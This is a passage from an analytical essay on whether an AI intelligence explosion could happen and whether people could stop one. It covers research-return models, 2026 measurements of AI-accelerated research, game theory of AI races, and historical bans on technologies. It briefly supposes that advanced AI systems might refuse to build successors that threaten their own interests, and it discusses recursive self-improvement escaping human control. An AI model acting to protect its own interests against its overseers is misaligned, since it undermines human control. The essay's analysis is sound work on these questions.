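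Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating all research effort as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Improving only efficiency makes people the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, while improving only capability forces developers to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

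An explosion requires an *r* above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, which suggests that the human bottleneck is shrinking much faster than an explosion requires. For efficiency, he divides annual growth of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold) by growth of 0.86 in research staff (about 2.4-fold) to get 1.07. Both values of *r* were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could make an explosion less likely, and largely omits the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

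The efficiency figure is also very uncertain. The falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance suggests growth of 1.17 a year, which would put *r* at about 1.4. But a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 depended on ever more computing power. Of the 6,930-fold total gain, only 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If only that part would continue on fixed hardware, *r* is about 0.1 and Thorstad is right by a wide margin.

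### What measurement would decide

The most useful number would be the rate at which AI companies improve their software for a fixed amount of computing power, divided by the growth rate of their research effort. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the efficiency rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

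The companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power goes into running AI systems that do research, and they ask for a breakdown of spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. They also propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. If doubling the labour made progress much faster with the same chips, the compute-bottleneck objection would be much weaker. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

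Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether growth would slow too soon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But developers were also using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. Larger inputs can speed up progress even as returns fall, as the history of chips shows.

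The clearest test would come when AI systems do nearly all of a company's research while its computing power stays roughly constant. If each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last, λ would be smaller than β and growth would be slowing, as Thorstad expects. If each took less time, he would be wrong about at least that stage. Two or three short doublings could still be a temporary speed-up, so the test would have to continue until the improvements that can only go a little further had been used up.

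## What AI's recent record shows about self-improvement

That test has not happened yet, because people still direct the research at the leading AI companies. The record of 2025 and 2026 can help answer two smaller questions: whether machines can match the best people at hard intellectual work, and whether AI is already speeding up AI research. An intelligence explosion requires machines to do both.

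### Three results in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered much of the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

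In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that some arrangements have more such pairs than his conjecture allows. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) credits the model with the disproof and nine outside mathematicians with verifying it.

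The third result is about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Over several decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually fall to 2. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, so that doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. In November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that outside researchers have since independently re-proved the faster method.

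This result does not necessarily help AI improve itself, even though training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large, and earlier record-setting methods were slower than ordinary ones at any size people use. The November proof, produced by an AI system, also establishes the lowest possible exponent, which even a superintelligence could not reduce. This fits Thorstad's suggestion that some algorithms may be close to the best possible.

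Still, machines have now solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years in one case and 167 in another. The machines had different amounts of help, and Alpöge's was the most visible. People also posed all three problems and decided that they were worth solving, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

### Why checkable work is easier for AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematics is among the most verifiable kinds of work.

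An automatic checker helps in two ways. During training, developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever the checker accepts an answer. Later, the model can afford to fail most of the time. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, independently of the others. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

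and the checker will pick out the successful one. Without a checker, someone would have to find a few good proofs among thousands of bad ones. Nobody has a checker for whether a research programme deserves five years of work.

AI research includes both kinds of task. A program can time a training script to see if a change made it faster, but deciding whether an idea merits an expensive training run takes judgement, because no one can test the idea without paying for the run. The only measure in Epoch AI's study that showed no acceleration may reflect this difference. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions.

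Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If the chasm they describe lasts, it would be a case of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which some abilities improve rapidly while others lag behind. This would matter most for a singularity if the lagging abilities included the judgement needed for good research.

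### OpenAI's loss curve

The most striking evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from OpenAI's records of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The standard score is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. You show the model some text it has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and take

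loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token).

A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability these models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

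OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this number is central. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the other methods in AI development harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The post gives the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

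A ratio like this depends heavily on the earlier, flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, so the steep line would show the company catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

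Even a real acceleration in loss may not mean an equal acceleration in intelligence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises 52% as fast as capability at the frontier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme hypothetical of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any test containing a Z.

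Broader measures show no matching break. Epoch AI's index puts the best public models at 144.6 points at the end of March 2025, 150.0 in early August and 158.6 in early March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year in both intervals. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own index shows no break around February either. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so test scores can rise while loss stays flat, or loss can fall while scores stay flat. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

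### What sped up at Anthropic

A loss curve can't show who or what caused the improvement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for the cause. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

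METR's main estimate is that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that adding other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

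Reinforcement learning is the main rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. Writing after METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, observed that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Reinforcement learning may have had the same effect at Anthropic a year later. Neither company's rate of improvement has doubled a second time.

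Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, rejects a related reading, in which one exceptional model, Claude Mythos, raised the scores and the pace then returned to normal. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that reading, but they are consistent with nostalgebraist's proposal that the pace doubled once and stayed at the new level. The table compares this with a pace that doubles every year. Its entries are years of progress at the old pace.

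| Time since the speed-up began | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 6 | 14 |
| 5 years | 10 | 62 |

Only the right-hand column resembles an intelligence explosion, and after one year the two columns are identical. METR's data cover about one year.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought examines what the assessment implies about the feedback loop, in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second link less, because experiments also need computing power. The pace of progress roughly doubled although growth in the computing power used for training did not speed up. This counts against the view that extra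 researchers are almost useless without extra chips, but it does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks an accelerating loop has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

### How spending can imitate self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software efficiency roughly doubles whenever research effort doubles. On that estimate, a company that triples its effort every year gets 1.6 doublings of efficiency a year. If it then raises its effort ninefold in a year by hiring people and buying chips, it gets 3.2 doublings. Its progress becomes twice as fast without any AI doing research, and the speed-up ends when the company can no longer expand so quickly.

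AI companies have had the money to do something like this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that their revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold (annualized) in 2026. Larger training runs can also reveal better algorithms. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but improves efficiency 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that kept enlarging its runs could mistake the benefit of scale for progress in software. Davidson suspects that companies measure their progress often enough to keep the distortion small.

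METR's finding about training computing power makes spending a weaker explanation at Anthropic, although hiring or the computing power for experiments could still have grown faster. OpenAI's curve is harder to interpret because it plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computing power on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from using more computing power.

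In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

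A few weeks later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort to hold its pace, and AI may be supplying that extra effort. In that case AI is helping to build its successors, but not enough to make progress accelerate.

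### Experiments on developers and researchers

Random assignment can separate the effect of AI from the effects of money, hiring and lucky timing. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This result describes the tools of early 2025, though critics of AI hype cited it widely.

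METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks, so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helps most.

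Asking people directly avoids this problem, but people often overestimate their gains from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work. METR's own staff, who knew about this tendency to overestimate, gave the lowest figures for value of any group.

In a newer pilot, METR asked all participants to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, giving some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is close to the quantity that the feedback loop depends on, which is how much faster AI research goes when the AI gets better. But the pilot covered only one task, on which progress could be measured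 by timing the program.

Speeding up individual tasks does not always produce more finished work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, but the firms' output, measured by completed tasks and projects, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the extra code and sent more of it back. Thorstad described this kind of bottleneck, though a company could remove it if AI became good enough to do the reviewing.

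Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar result in social science. In a trial, 400 researchers received two months' access to Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers often take longer than six months to write, so the extra projects may still produce some.

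### Which claims of impossibility the evidence weakens

The mathematical results count most against claims that machines must fall short of the best human reasoning. Hutter could not rule out that people are already close to the best possible performance, but in mathematics at least, there was room to do better than people. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that only looks capable, but a proof passes the Lean proof checker only if it is valid. These results don't affect their theorem, which is about imitating people.

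Dettmers's practical argument also looks somewhat weaker now. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling had one or two years left, but OpenAI's loss then fell faster than before. The second of those years has only just begun, so his forecast could still come true.

The evidence is mixed on Thorstad's view that growth will slow too soon for a singularity. Someone who held that view would not have expected the doubled pace at Anthropic, and if METR is right about the cause, AI is already adding substantially to research effort. Google DeepMind's steady index and the backlog of unreviewed code at ordinary firms fit his view better. None of these figures settles the matter, because none comes from a company that held its computing power constant.

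Such data cannot test other objections. If Searle is right, a program that proves the Riemann hypothesis understands none of it, and if Kelly is right, it is still not "smarter than humans" in any overall sense. Lucas's argument does not depend on how many theorems a machine can prove. The physical limits are the same as in 2024, and a government could still try to stop AI research.

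## The view that people or accidents could stop it

A singularity might be possible in every sense and still never happen, because people decide against it or a disaster prevents it. Chalmers calls these motivational and situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, when nobody wants to take the next step, and active prevention, when somebody stops those who do. Defeaters could stop progress at any stage in his argument. For example, a war could destroy the chip industry before anyone builds human-level AI, or governments could halt research soon after someone does.

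Nobody can prevent something that is already impossible. A law against perpetual motion machines wouldn't be the reason nobody has one. People who want governments to ban superintelligence therefore disagree with Landgrebe and Smith, who think mathematics already rules it out. But they could still support the same policy. Someone who gives a singularity only a 5% chance might support a ban as insurance, and someone who gives it no chance might want the same limits on data centres because of the electricity they use.

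This also makes prevention hard to recognise afterwards. If governments banned large training runs in 2030 and no superintelligence had appeared by 2100, historians could not tell from those facts alone whether the ban had worked or progress would have stalled anyway.

### Disasters

Chalmers could not rule out a world war or a nanotechnology accident that ended all technological progress, and he said AI systems might cause such a disaster. Most disasters would not end progress altogether. For example, one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. A war there could delay AI for years, but engineers elsewhere would still know how to build new factories.

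Only an extreme disaster would permanently prevent a singularity. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition. Human extinction would prevent a singularity unless machines survived and continued the work. Recurrent collapse would prevent one only if every new civilisation also fell before reaching it.

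Prinz expected a disaster to come before a singularity. In 2012, separately from his argument that we may be living in a simulation, he suggested that people might first destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied, "Perhaps so, perhaps not." His conclusion covered only what would happen without defeaters, meaning events such as disasters that would prevent a singularity, so he did not need to dispute this.

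Prinz's suggestion is stronger the longer a singularity would take to arrive. Suppose the chance of a disaster large enough to end AI research is 0.2% a year. The chance of at least one such disaster is then about 6% over thirty years and 45% over three hundred. The risk of disaster is therefore a serious reason to doubt Chalmers's cautious forecast of superintelligence within centuries, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast of superintelligence by 2050.

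### Why a ban might fail

The best-known argument against prevention is that competition would keep the work going. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He also thought that building strict rules into machines would fail, because the rules would make the machines less capable and competitors would build unrestricted ones.

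Vinge allowed for accidents. In a response printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he set aside "catastrophic failures" such as nuclear war before calling a future without a singularity perhaps the most bizarre outcome. So his claim that a singularity will happen if it can is about motives. He thinks people will never all hold back at once.

Cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, reasoned in the same way when Chalmers discussed the subject with them. They agreed that the risk of an intelligence explosion would not lead the government to try to prevent human-level AI, since stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Chalmers remarked that one might even expect an AI arms race at some point, once people understood the possible consequences.

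Bostrom conjectures that, even without rivalry, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. He argues that funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. If governments banned self-improving AI but let chips and ordinary software keep improving, a project that needs a giant data centre today might eventually fit in an office.

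Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever achieve it, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that no ban can last assumes the conclusion. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it is compatible with a delay of a thousand years. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it, so people might learn how to start an intelligence explosion and never start one.

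In a later paper, *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom considers how to protect civilisation from a future technology that would devastate it by default. He concludes that a general ability to do so would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist now. If superintelligence is such a technology, preventing it could be possible but extremely intrusive, which gives people a reason to resist a ban.

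### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, tests the argument from competition with simple game theory in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon that costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses only the 1 unit it spent. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does, which is how Vinge and the West Point officers saw AI.

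Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything. If that happens, both players lose their 10 units, and anyone who built also loses the 1 unit spent on building. If the chance of destruction is 50%, a player who builds alone is equally likely to gain 9 units or lose 11, an average loss of 1. The table gives one player's average result for each combination of choices.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
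|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start building, but if either expects the other to build, both will.

The same arithmetic works for any probability of destruction, *p*. Building alone beats holding back if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 45%. Joining a rival who is already building beats holding back if *p* is below 90%. Players therefore always race if the risk is below 45%, copy each other if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is higher.

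Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that the loss from human extinction is far more than ten times the expense of a research programme. If that loss is set at 1,000 units, the highest risk of destruction at which a player would start a race falls from 45% to about 0.9%. The highest risk at which a player would join one stays at 90%, because a player who holds back while the rival builds faces the same risk anyway. A government that put the risk at 5% would therefore join a race but not start one. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in her survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%.

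If this model is roughly right, governments could agree to stop without acting against their own interests, but each would have to believe that the danger is real and that the others have stopped. Competition makes prevention difficult mainly because those beliefs are hard to establish. A government that sees almost no danger would still race, as Vinge expected.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

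Grace also disputes the idea that economic forces push every valuable technology into existence. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She argues that these delays show that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressure on them is weaker than most people think.

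Social norms can also restrain a technology, without a global agreement. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, though no treaty forbids it and many people think they look better than modern ones. AI research could similarly lose staff and funding if it came to seem disreputable. However, a norm against old-fashioned clothes still works when a few people ignore it. Whether a norm against building superintelligence would still work in that case depends on how much money and equipment the project needs.

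James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He argues that the AI industry manufactures the impression that superintelligence is inevitable. Executives describe it as something that will come whether people like it or not. Investors then fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation to protect their national champions. Talk of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. He thinks different choices about funding and attention would produce a different future, and suggests international agreements to limit the most dangerous areas of AI research.

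O'Sullivan gives good reasons to distrust executives who call their own product inevitable, but a self-serving forecast can still come true. His account of how the prediction fulfils itself also supports the opposing view. If every company invests because the others do, no single company can stop the process by changing its mind, even though the process depends on human decisions. He establishes that governments and companies acting together could choose not to build superintelligence, but he leaves open whether they could coordinate well enough to do so.

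Modis, who predicts a slowdown in any case from his growth curves, thinks that societies check runaway trends without a central plan. His examples are deaths in car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation. He also suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear power in the 1980s may have been reacting to its excessive growth rate rather than to the technology itself, since nuclear power later began to make a comeback. Kurzweil replied in the same volume that these trends have no bearing on his forecast because none of them involves an information technology.

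A bigger problem with the car example is that societies made driving safer with seat belts, better roads and drink-driving laws, but kept building cars. A society might likewise control the accidents, frauds and job losses that AI causes while AI kept improving. These examples also involve harm that built up in public over many years, which gave people time to respond. A slow intelligence explosion would also give them time, but one that took only months might not.

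Machines might also decide against a singularity. Chalmers notes that AI+ systems could be disinclined to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realised that more intelligent machines would threaten their own interests. A single AI+ system that badly wanted to build a successor could overcome this, but only if it came first, since existing AI+ systems might otherwise control it.

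According to Awret, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to prevent a singularity for ever or delay it until people understood how to manage one. It would stop the process between AI+ and AI++, so Chalmers's first two premises would come true and the third would not. The plan would be difficult to carry out, because people would have to build a system more intelligent than themselves and be sure that it would never improve itself.

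### Four technologies that people restrained

Human cloning is the most successful case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, and in almost thirty years nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Laws are only part of the reason, since the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations declaration of 2005 isn't binding. Cloning is also dangerous. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai reported that they had cloned macaque monkeys, but got only two healthy babies from 21 surrogate mothers. And cloning offers very little that people want, because couples who want a child nearly always have safer options.

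Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, because parents can pass the changes on to all their descendants. Grace considers it a notable example of restraint, since countries have barely pursued it even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. An international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy. Less than three years later, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and scientists around the world condemned him. There was no rush to copy him, and the norm survived because producing two edited babies does not make it easier to produce more.

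Biological weapons show how badly a treaty can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans their development and stockpiling but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and no country has used them on a large scale since. Armies also had practical reasons to avoid them, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. But the treaty failed to stop their development in one of the world's two most powerful countries for almost two decades.

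Of the four, nuclear power is the closest to AI in commercial value. Public opposition and high costs slowed it for decades but didn't stop it. Opposition grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, while delays and new safety rules made reactors more expensive. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from more than 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in the early 2020s, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. But France still got most of its electricity from nuclear power, China built dozens of reactors, and in 2024 the world's reactors generated more electricity than ever before.

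AI has none of the features that made cloning easy to stop. It is enormously valuable to the companies and countries that have it and is already in everyday use. But a ban on AI might be much easier to enforce than the ban on biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory from outside, whereas a gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as a large city and depends on chips that only a few factories can make. Enforcement would be easier only while progress requires huge amounts of hardware.

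A secret AI project would also differ from a secret weapons programme because one success could lead to others. The Soviet Union could keep its anthrax in storage, but in an intelligence explosion each system helps to build the next, so a single violation might be enough to cause a singularity. The danger of a violation therefore depends on how many visible steps come after it. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting each round of improvement. A violator who needs three rounds has a 73% chance of going undetected, but one who needs 49, as in the case where each generation is 10% more intelligent, has a 0.6% chance. The slow, expensive growth that Thorstad expects would therefore make prevention easier, even if it didn't rule out a singularity by itself.

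### Delay and permanent prevention

All four cases cover less than a lifetime, so they are evidence that people can delay a technology but not that they can prevent it forever. Chalmers similarly wrote that active prevention was entirely possible but might not succeed indefinitely.

The difference is easy to calculate if a ban has the same chance of failing every year, independently of what happened before. With a yearly chance of failure *p*, the probability that the ban is still intact after *T* years is

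(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If a ban has a 1% risk of failing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. With any constant risk above zero, the ban eventually fails, so a permanent ban needs a risk that keeps shrinking.

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Intact after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
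| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 99% | 73% | Less than 0.001% | 0% |

In the third row, the risk of the ban failing falls fast enough to give it an 82% chance of lasting forever. That might happen if the skills and factories disappeared, or if later generations came to see building superintelligence as most people now see slavery. The last row is closer to what Bostrom's conjecture suggests. A ban on AI becomes harder to enforce if chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so a ban with a 99% chance of surviving its first decade could still be almost certain to fail within a century.

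The model is too simple in one respect, because a failed ban can sometimes be restored. The norm against editing embryos recovered after He Jiankui broke it. A ban on AI could also recover if the violator still had years of work to do.

Even a temporary delay matters. Grace complains that people dismiss any restraint that can't be permanent as worthless, when they should ask how long it would last. A delay can make a dated forecast wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, and a ten-year pause could push it past that date. No pause, however long, could refute his claim that a singularity will happen if it can, because that claim has no date. A delay can also lead to permanent prevention if a disaster happens in the meantime or if people use the time to build stronger institutions.

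### What people are trying now

The best-known agreement of 2026 would not stop a singularity. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Despite its name, the accord is about AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company might delay a system if auditors found it dangerous, but it could meet both commitments and keep building AI that designs better AI.

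Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won and the ruling survived appeal, it would bind only those five companies. Developers in China and other American companies could continue. The ruling would then delay development by about as long as the five companies' lead over other developers, unless other governments followed the court's example.

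The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry. The statement has no legal force. Even if the ban became law, it would last only until both conditions were met, and a singularity could follow. A law would also have to specify which research to stop, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

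The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has tried to fill in those details. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is built around a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take

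10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

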